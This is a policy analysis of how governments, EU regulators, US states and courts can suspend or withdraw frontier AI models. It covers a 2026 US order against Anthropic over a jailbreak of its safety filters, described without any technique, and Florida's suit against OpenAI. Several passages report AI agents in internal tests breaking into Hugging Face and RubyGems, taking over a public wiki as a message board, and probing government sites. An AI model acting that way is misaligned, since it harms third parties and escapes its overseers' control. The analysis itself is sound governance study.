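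From the first evening, Anthropic maintained that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) did not mention the exploit code, but later tests supported the company on that point as well. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

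Anthropic stood to gain a great deal from that result, but anyone with Amazon's report can repeat the test on the same models, which are publicly available and come from three companies. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending software ask all the time. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

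None of this shows that Fable 5 was safe. A filter that lets through a harmless request it should have blocked might also let through a harmful one, and the model behind Fable's filters had exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic says it deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a jailbreak could get some of those through without getting anywhere near the model's dangerous abilities. The company said nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak that unlocked a whole class of those abilities, though it expected that someone eventually might.

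Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says the underlying disagreement is over when to restrict a model. One standard is to restrict a model only if it lets an enemy do more than they already could. By that standard, Amazon's finding gave the government very little reason to act. The other is to restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, even if that ability is available elsewhere. This would apply to nearly every frontier model, but Hoefer takes it seriously because a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. It is also easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

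Evidence that an enemy was already using the jailbreak would have been a better reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The report relied on one unnamed source, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion. If true, the report would explain both the hurry and the choice of export law, but the government has published no evidence for it.

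After the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the AI testing unit of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the shutdown. CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

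### Disputed process and mixed motives

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models. Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay calling for this power, with decisions based on outside assessment and protected against political favouritism. Anthropic objected to how the government acted. Officials described the jailbreak to the company only verbally, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and nobody had published a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government steps in. Anthropic said the process should have been "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

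In the settlement, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He gave no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

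Some people suspect that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" vindicated the Pentagon's decision to throw the company out. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the later talks went more smoothly because Amodei kept out of them and his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick instead. This suggests that the dispute was not purely technical.

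There is also good evidence that the concern was real. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if Anthropic suffered. The National Security Agency had wanted controls before anyone reported the jailbreak. Officials denied any link to the Pentagon dispute and told Axios that other models were not yet as capable as Mythos, which would explain why they did not act against those models.

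Courts later reached different conclusions in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down one supply-chain designation as unlawful retaliation against a critic of the government. In September, a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, and found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Neither case addressed whether the June order was justified. The most likely explanation for that order is that officials were genuinely alarmed and were also less patient with Anthropic than they would have been with a company they trusted.

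### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, the government got a similar result from OpenAI without one, when two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were, but said in a statement that it did not want this to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July.

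A White House official said of OpenAI's release that "no such permission is required or granted" in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). That accurately describes the executive order, but OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as a requirement, because an emergency order had just taken a rival's two best models offline in one evening.

This counts slightly against the idea that the administration only cared about Anthropic. It also suggests that the June order's main effect may have been on other companies. A request doesn't need a legal basis, so a court could not reject it for lacking one.

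The launch limits could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began two days after the general release. The limits controlled which customers could use GPT-5.6, but the agents behind the attack were running in OpenAI's own tests.

### What the June order proves

The order shows that a government can shut down a leading commercial model within hours, even if the company objects. Anthropic complied less than five hours after receiving the letter. By comparison, OpenAI first saw agents misbehaving 54 days before the alert that made it stop its tests.

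That comparison makes the government look better than it should, because Amazon had already found the problem and written it up. Anthropic had told officials about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company. The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. It acted quickly once a powerful company called, but that doesn't guarantee it would notice a danger nobody reported.

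Lutnick's legal authority to shut down the models was doubtful, but for 18 days it worked as well as solid authority would have, because Anthropic chose to comply. In the short run, a government needs only a legal claim that the company would rather not defy. Over months, a court might reject that claim, so doubtful authority is more useful for an emergency pause than for a permanent ban.

The order may make governments less likely to hear about future dangers. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI developers might become less open with officials. A company that finds a flaw in a partner's model now has a reason to tell only the partner. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". But Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its models and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, so officials should learn more from Anthropic.

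### False alarms

If Anthropic's tests are right, the June order was largely a false alarm. It also cut off hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK that had been using Fable 5, according to Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament.

False alarms become more common as more people gain the power to stop a system. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes the general problem. If several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each will take it if they think it is a good idea, the action will happen even if only one of them overestimates its benefits. Such a mistake becomes more likely as the number of people grows, even if nearly all of them judge well.

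Suppose that five actors can each shut down an AI system: its managers, the board, a regulator, a court and a cloud provider. Each wrongly decides to stop a safe system 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five correctly leave it alone is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the chance of a wrongful shutdown is:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

Requiring some of the actors to agree would reduce false alarms but let more dangerous systems keep running. All the numbers are invented, including the table's assumption that each actor has a 50% chance of deciding to stop a dangerous system.

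| Who must decide to stop the system | Chance of stopping a safe system | Chance of stopping a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| A single actor, with no others able to act | 5% | 50% |
| Any one of the five | 23% | 97% |
| At least two of the five | 2% | 81% |
| At least three of the five | 0.1% | 50% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous systems are and how much harm they do. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 systems are dangerous. If any one of the five actors can stop a system, they will stop about 48 dangerous systems and 215 safe ones, so around four in five shutdowns will be mistakes. If two must agree, they will stop about 41 dangerous systems and 21 safe ones. Letting any one actor decide catches about eight more dangerous systems but wrongly stops about 193 more safe ones. That is worth it if missing a dangerous system is at least 25 times as bad as wrongly stopping a safe one,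 which would easily be true of a model that could help someone black out a country but not of one that helps people find minor bugs.

Real actors are not independent. In June, Amazon and the government reacted to the same report. Actors who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring a second opinion protects against fewer mistakes than the table suggests. A second opinion is more useful if it comes from someone who has tested the model separately, as CAISI did after the order.

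Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position share what they know before acting and give weight to each other's views. A common standard would help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If such a standard cut each actor's error rate from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of the five would wrongly shut a system down would fall from 23% to about 5%.

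Whether a mistaken shutdown can be undone also matters. Lutnick reversed his order after 18 days, and Anthropic could turn the models back on because it still had the weights. Deleting the weights would have been much harder to undo. It would make sense to let one actor pause a model for a few days, but to require several to agree before anyone destroys it.

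## What regulators can order under ordinary law

A regulator acting under ordinary law has to give reasons, hear the company out and defend its decision in court if the company appeals. The US Commerce Department skipped nearly all of this when it took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. An ordinary order takes longer but is harder to overturn, and it usually specifies what the company must fix.

The European Union has the clearest power of this kind over frontier models. No US law was written to give an agency this power, although several bills in Congress would do so.

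### The EU's powers to withdraw a system or model

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a product, such as a chatbot, built on a model. Regulators can withdraw a model or a system, which stops further supply, or recall it, which also disables copies already in use. For a model that customers reach over the internet, both mean cutting off access.

| Target | Who can act | Threshold | In force? |
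|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for banned purposes (Article 5) | National authorities or the European Commission's AI Office | The system does something on the banned list, such as manipulating people in harmful ways | Yes, with two more bans since 2 December 2026 |
| Systems that present a risk (Article 79) | National authorities | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a breach of the Act | Yes, but most duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
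| General-purpose models (Article 93) | The Commission, through the AI Office | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

The threshold for withdrawing an AI model is surprisingly loose. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition. EU courts would still expect a withdrawal to be proportionate, so the Commission would probably want an evaluation first.

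Formally, the Commission "requests" a withdrawal, but it can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a 3% fine would equal about 55 days of its EU sales, so a company that cared only about money might prefer paying the fine to a long withdrawal. Withdrawing would be somewhat less expensive than this comparison suggests, because a company that stops serving customers also saves on computing power. If it refused, its directors would also be knowingly breaking the law, and the Commission could open another case.

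The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, made the AI Office exclusively responsible in most cases for enforcing the rules on a product when one company builds both the product and its model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The AI Office's new powers include inspecting premises and imposing daily penalties, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The penalties can reach 5% of average daily revenue, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026). For the company in the example, that is a quarter of its daily European revenue.

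The same amendments postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). National authorities therefore have Article 79's procedure but can't yet enforce many of the duties it was designed for. The two new bans cover systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

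### From complaint to appeal

A normal EU case against a general-purpose model could go through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint or report | A business customer, a whistleblower or the developer alerts the AI Office | No deadline for the AI Office to act |
| Request for information | The Commission asks the developer for documents | The Commission sets a deadline each time |
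| Evaluation | Officials or outside experts test the model if the documents don't settle the matter | No limit on how long testing can take |
| Chance to respond | The developer comments on the planned measure | At least 10 working days, unless the case is urgent |
| Order | The Commission restricts, withdraws or recalls the model | The Commission sets the date |
| Fine for disobeying | The Commission sends preliminary findings and the developer replies | At least 21 days to reply |
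| Appeal | The developer goes to the EU's General Court | About two months to file, and often more than a year for a judgment |

The Commission would need about 14 weeks to reach an order if it gave a developer three weeks to answer questions, tested the model for two months and then allowed the minimum time for a response. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for information, access to the model or its withdrawal. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

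The European Commission can act faster under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lets officials keep a model off the market as an interim measure if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. It also lets them demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including its weights. A developer could argue in court, though none has yet, that the Commission could not give itself the interim power in a regulation about procedure, since Article 93 of the Act does not mention it.

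A national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act can give the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority must impose a provisional ban or restriction in its own country. The European Commission's *Article 79* then gives other countries three months to object, or 30 days if the system is for a banned purpose. If somebody objects, the Commission has six months from the original notification, or 60 days for a banned purpose, to decide whether the measure was justified. The rest of the EU may therefore keep using a system for months after one country has stopped it.

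Many EU member states were also slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The deadline was August 2025.

A national authority that suspects a product like ChatGPT can ask the AI Office to investigate, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

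### The first four months of EU enforcement

The Commission had not ordered any developer to withdraw a model by early December 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 developers received one, mostly companies not already talking to the AI Office.

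In September, the European Commission began looking into an incident in May in which thousands of OpenAI's agents had allegedly taken over a German-language public wiki (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). The agents had been using the site as a message board. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

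*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that officials were still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in late November how many incidents there had been and how they had affected the EU. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month. OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in 138 days before that article.

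This slow pace is partly deliberate. The European Commission (2026) calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if talks are not enough. Developers share more when they don't expect an order, and talks can fix a minor problem faster than a legal case can. But a dangerous model keeps running while the talks continue.

Jurisdiction may be a bigger problem than speed. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, report that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. As with the duty to report incidents, the doubt is about whether the Act applies to models running in internal tests. Even if the Commission wins that argument, withdrawing a model from the European market would not by itself stop a company from running it in an American data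 centre.

The Commission also needs enough experts to prove its case. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since written to EU leaders, urging them to go as far as removing models from the market if necessary. The groups also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, which officials can't easily check.

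CCIA Europe, a technology lobby, asked in its *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026) for stronger rights of defence for companies and better protection for the models that officials examine. Some of this is reasonable, because an official with a copy of a model's weights could leak them. But more procedural steps would also give a developer more time to keep selling a model the Commission wants to stop.

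Because Europe depends on American models, withdrawing one would harm Europeans too. Cornelißen advises project managers to treat the loss of a model in the EU as an unlikely but serious risk and to plan for a second supplier. If many businesses did so, the Commission could more easily withdraw a model, because fewer businesses would have to stop work.

### What US states can stop

California and New York have the best-known state laws on frontier models, and neither lets an agency order a model offline.

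California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer broke a promise in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions, the state's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation, a tiny amount compared with the revenue from a leading model. The developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

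New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

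California nearly went further in 2024 with SB 1047. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The company would have held this kill switch, although TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes it as government-accessible. The attorney general could have asked a court to order a stop. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

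A state that wanted a stronger law would also have to contend with the federal government, which has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not cancel any state law, since that takes a court or Congress, but it makes passing one riskier.

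Congress has considered overriding the states too. The draft Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal proposal yet on frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

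### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, the main proposals were the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Unlike earlier proposals, none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it seven weeks after that draft appeared, on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan's revised version would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to explain why a model was too dangerous without being able to cite a rule the developer had broken. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases favors this flexibility because he thinks fixed rules would soon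 go out of date. He wants the government to rely on competing independent verifiers, though a developer that can choose its verifier may choose a lenient one.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials were unsure about a model, it would stay unreleased, whereas under a law that let them act only after release, it would stay on sale until they had built a case against it. Requiring approval therefore shifts the burden of delay from the public to the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement is effective only if the government's testers can keep up with every frontier release. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing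 by a new industry of private assessors.

Approval before release would still do little about a model that causes harm during internal testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to addressing this by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the Mythos models have existed.

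Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill would apply only to risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. None of the break-ins of 2026 came near that threshold. A single federal agency would be simpler for companies to deal with and less likely to raise false alarms, but if its officials were reluctant to act, no state could step in.

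Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a strong bill. President Trump could still veto it.

### The UK and China

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, but the government gave it no legal power to stop a model. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can act against illegal content online, and in serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a service. It would struggle to use that power against a model that hacks other companies.

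TechRound asked six experts whether governments should be able to switch off powerful models. Mike Litvinenko, who runs a technology company, wanted a public body with technical skill, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. Another founder, Ryoji Morii, worried that a government could abuse the power if too few people held it, but that the power would be useless in an emergency if too many people shared it. Rafael Sarim Oezdemir, who works in online retail, trusted neither companies nor individual governments and proposed an independent international authority. Such an authority would avoid some conflicts of interest, but governments would have to give it powers that most have not given their own regulators.

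China has something close to a licensing system. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can prevent a launch without evidence of harm by withholding registration. They can also order a company to fix or suspend its service, and they can have foreign services blocked. But the assessment focuses heavily on political and other forbidden content, and the rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

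### Orders in practice

Regulators have stopped several AI products under ordinary law. Most of these regulators used data protection, obscenity or road safety rules because no AI-specific law applied.

| Case | Legal ground | Time to act | Time to restoration | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy, February 2023 | Data protection, especially of children | Unclear | About 20 weeks until the regulator suspended its order | Italy |
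| ChatGPT, Italy, March 2023 | Data protection | 10 days after a data leak | 4 weeks | Italy |
| Cruise's driverless cars, California, October 2023 | Public safety and misleading the regulator | 22 days after a crash | Never | California by order, then all US cities by choice |
| DeepSeek, Italy, January 2025 | Data protection | 2 days after the regulator's first questions | Unclear | Italy, and only partly |
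| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, January 2026 | Rules on obscene online content | About two weeks after the first reports | 12 days in Malaysia, 22 in Indonesia | Those two countries |

EU privacy law lets Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, limit the use of personal data immediately and investigate afterwards. On 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying the company had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. It restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data and an age check. The Garante fined the company €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

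The Garante had used the same power eight weeks earlier against Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner, because the regulator feared it could harm children and emotionally vulnerable people. Replika's maker cut back sexual conversations for all users that month, but it is unclear whether the Italian order was the reason.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, resisted more. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked what data it collected, and the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but its website still worked at first. The company had published its model's weights, and the order could not affect copies that people had downloaded.

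Privacy law was a convenient tool in all three cases because the Garante only needed grounds to suspect misuse of personal data, not proof that anyone had been hurt. A model that could help build a weapon but handled personal data lawfully would give the Garante no reason to act.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, without waiting for the company to cooperate. In late December 2025, users found that Grok would edit photos to undress women and children. Malaysia's regulator sent X two notices in early January and found the replies inadequate. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines soon followed. Users could get around the blocks by hiding their location. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced on 14 January that it would stop Grok, for all users, from undressing real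 people in pictures. The countries lifted their blocks after the company promised safeguards.

These blocks affected a small share of Grok's users, so they probably did not force the change by themselves. X also faced investigations in Britain and California and pressure from the EU. Several regulators acting at once can threaten more of a company's revenue than any one of them can alone.

The Cruise case shows what a regulator can do when a company needs its permission to operate. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise initially showed it footage that ended before the dragging. Lawyers Cruise later hired found that staff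 had tried to play the whole video but had connection problems, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud.

The department received the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It had to find only that the cars were not safe for the public, without suing or proving that they were worse than human drivers. It could also rely on Cruise's misleading account. The suspension covered California and still allowed tests with a human at the wheel. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country. It never got the California permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, blaming the cost and growing competition.

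The permit system helped the department even before the crash. In August 2023, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the company's taxis collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed the same day. Frontier AI developers need no such permit in the US or the EU, so regulators there start from a weaker position than California's did.

### Withdrawals under threat

Regulators achieve more than their formal orders show, because companies often give way before an order is issued. In June 2023, Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data regulator said it had not received enough information. Google launched the chatbot about a month later with more privacy controls. In April 2024, the European Commission threatened TikTok with an emergency order over a scheme that paid users to watch videos, which officials feared was addictive. TikTok suspended the scheme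 in the EU two days later and eventually ended it there permanently.

If threats cause many of these decisions, companies deserve less credit for stopping systems. In Perez's data, companies decided on 76 stops and governments ordered 58. If a quarter of the company decisions came after a regulator's threat (an invented share), counting those 19 as government stops would put governments ahead, 77 to 57.

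But the companies in these examples gave up fairly little. They delayed a launch, withdrew a feature or pulled out of a small market. A developer might resist much harder if a regulator threatened its main model worldwide. The threat also has to be believable. TikTok knew that the Commission could impose its order within days, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have spent months answering the AI Office's questions without having to withdraw anything.

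## How courts can order a system stopped

A court can order a company to stop its system, and can fine or jail people who defy the order. But a judge can't act until somebody sues, and a full lawsuit often takes years. A plaintiff who wants a dangerous system stopped sooner must ask for a temporary injunction, which applies while the case is pending. In an emergency, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days, which lasts until a fuller hearing.

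### What a plaintiff has to show

The US Supreme Court set out the test for federal courts in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about whether Navy sonar would injure whales. State courts use similar tests. A plaintiff must show that:

- They will probably win the case. Showing that a model is dangerous is not enough, because the company must also have broken a law or a legal duty. Someone who fears that a model will help terrorists next year may have no claim at all, since negligence law mostly compensates people who have already been hurt.
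- They will probably suffer irreparable harm before the trial, meaning harm that money can't make good later. Death counts, but lost income usually doesn't.
- The hardship they would suffer without the order outweighs the hardship it would cause the company. Locking one account costs a developer almost nothing, while taking its main model offline for a year could cost billions.
- The order is in the public interest. For a popular model, the judge would have to consider everyone who relies on it, including hospitals and businesses.

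In *Winter*, lower courts had restricted the Navy's sonar partly because harm to the whales was possible. The Supreme Court ruled that harm must be likely, and lifted the disputed restrictions mainly because the Navy needed realistic training.

That makes it hard to stop a model over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, had proposed a more flexible rule, which is to grant the injunction if

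P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

Here P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, H(plaintiff) is the irreparable harm the plaintiff will suffer without the order, and H(defendant) is the irreparable harm the order will do to the defendant.

In the earlier example, a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and stopping it would cost $500 million. If a state sued on behalf of everyone at risk, the judge would weigh that cost against an expected harm of $1 billion. Under Posner's rule, the judge should stop the model if the state has more than a one in three chance of winning. Under *Winter*, the judge should probably refuse even if the state is certain to win, because a 1% chance of harm doesn't make harm likely. *Winter*'s stricter test therefore excludes the unlikely but enormous harms that worry people most about frontier models.

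Judges have occasionally been more cautious. In March 1979, a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb, but thought the consequences of being wrong were too terrible to risk. A statute specifically allowed such an injunction, and the government has no equivalent statute for AI models. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others published similar information.

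Evidence is also a problem, because the best evidence about a model is in its developer's records, and courts usually hear requests for a temporary injunction before the plaintiff has had much chance to demand them. METR's reviewers saw non-public material from Anthropic and still couldn't confidently rule out serious misalignment. A judge might have to decide within days, with less material than they had and no technical training.

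An earlier incident helps a plaintiff seeking an injunction, but it may not be enough. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could sue for damages but couldn't get an injunction against chokeholds, because he hadn't shown that the police were likely to choke him again. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI for an injunction in August 2026, OpenAI could have replied that it had stopped the test and closed the holes.

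Private plaintiffs usually also have to post a bond to cover the company's losses in case the injunction turns out to be wrong. For a leading model, the bond could be hundreds of millions of dollars. Judges can set a lower amount, and in Florida they can waive the bond when the state is the plaintiff.

### Florida v. OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the case in a state court in Highlands County against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. He had already opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI said the chatbot had given the gunman factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged harm, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

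The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims:

| Legal theory | Claims | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair and deceptive business practices | 4 | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it knew otherwise, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
| Negligence and gross negligence | 2 | OpenAI tested ChatGPT too little and ignored its own scientists' warnings |
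| Product liability | 2 | ChatGPT has a defective design and inadequate warnings |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 | OpenAI falsely told families that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| Public nuisance | 1 | ChatGPT endangers public health and safety in Florida |

Uthmeier asked the court for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and orders against misleading the public and collecting children's data unlawfully. He did not ask it to halt any model. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* reports that he said at a press conference that OpenAI should be "opening up their checkbook" and adding parental controls. His nuisance claim could go further, because he asked the court to declare that selling and distributing ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance, and courts can order people to end a nuisance.

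OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. The company argued that the case raised questions of federal law because Florida relied on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. On 10 July Florida asked her to return the case to state court, saying that it had cited the act only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under state law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt to delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). In September the federal court found that it had no jurisdiction over these state-law claims and returned the case (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

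The choice between state and federal court could also affect what Uthmeier has to prove. Florida's appeal courts have presumed irreparable harm when a public body sues to enforce a law that protects the public, so in state court he may not have to prove it, though it is the hardest part of the test. A federal judge would probably have required him to. The year before, a federal judge had denied him a temporary injunction to keep children off Snapchat because the state law behind the request was probably unconstitutional, and had also refused to return that case to state court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025).

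Uthmeier asked for much more on 28 September, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. He moved for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion also targets the chatbot's use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations.

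As evidence, Florida cited the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack on the software service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal. It also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, write that most of the incidents investigated so far had caused no known real-world harm. The number of incidents makes another one likely, but it doesn't show that the next one will do irreparable harm to anyone in Florida.

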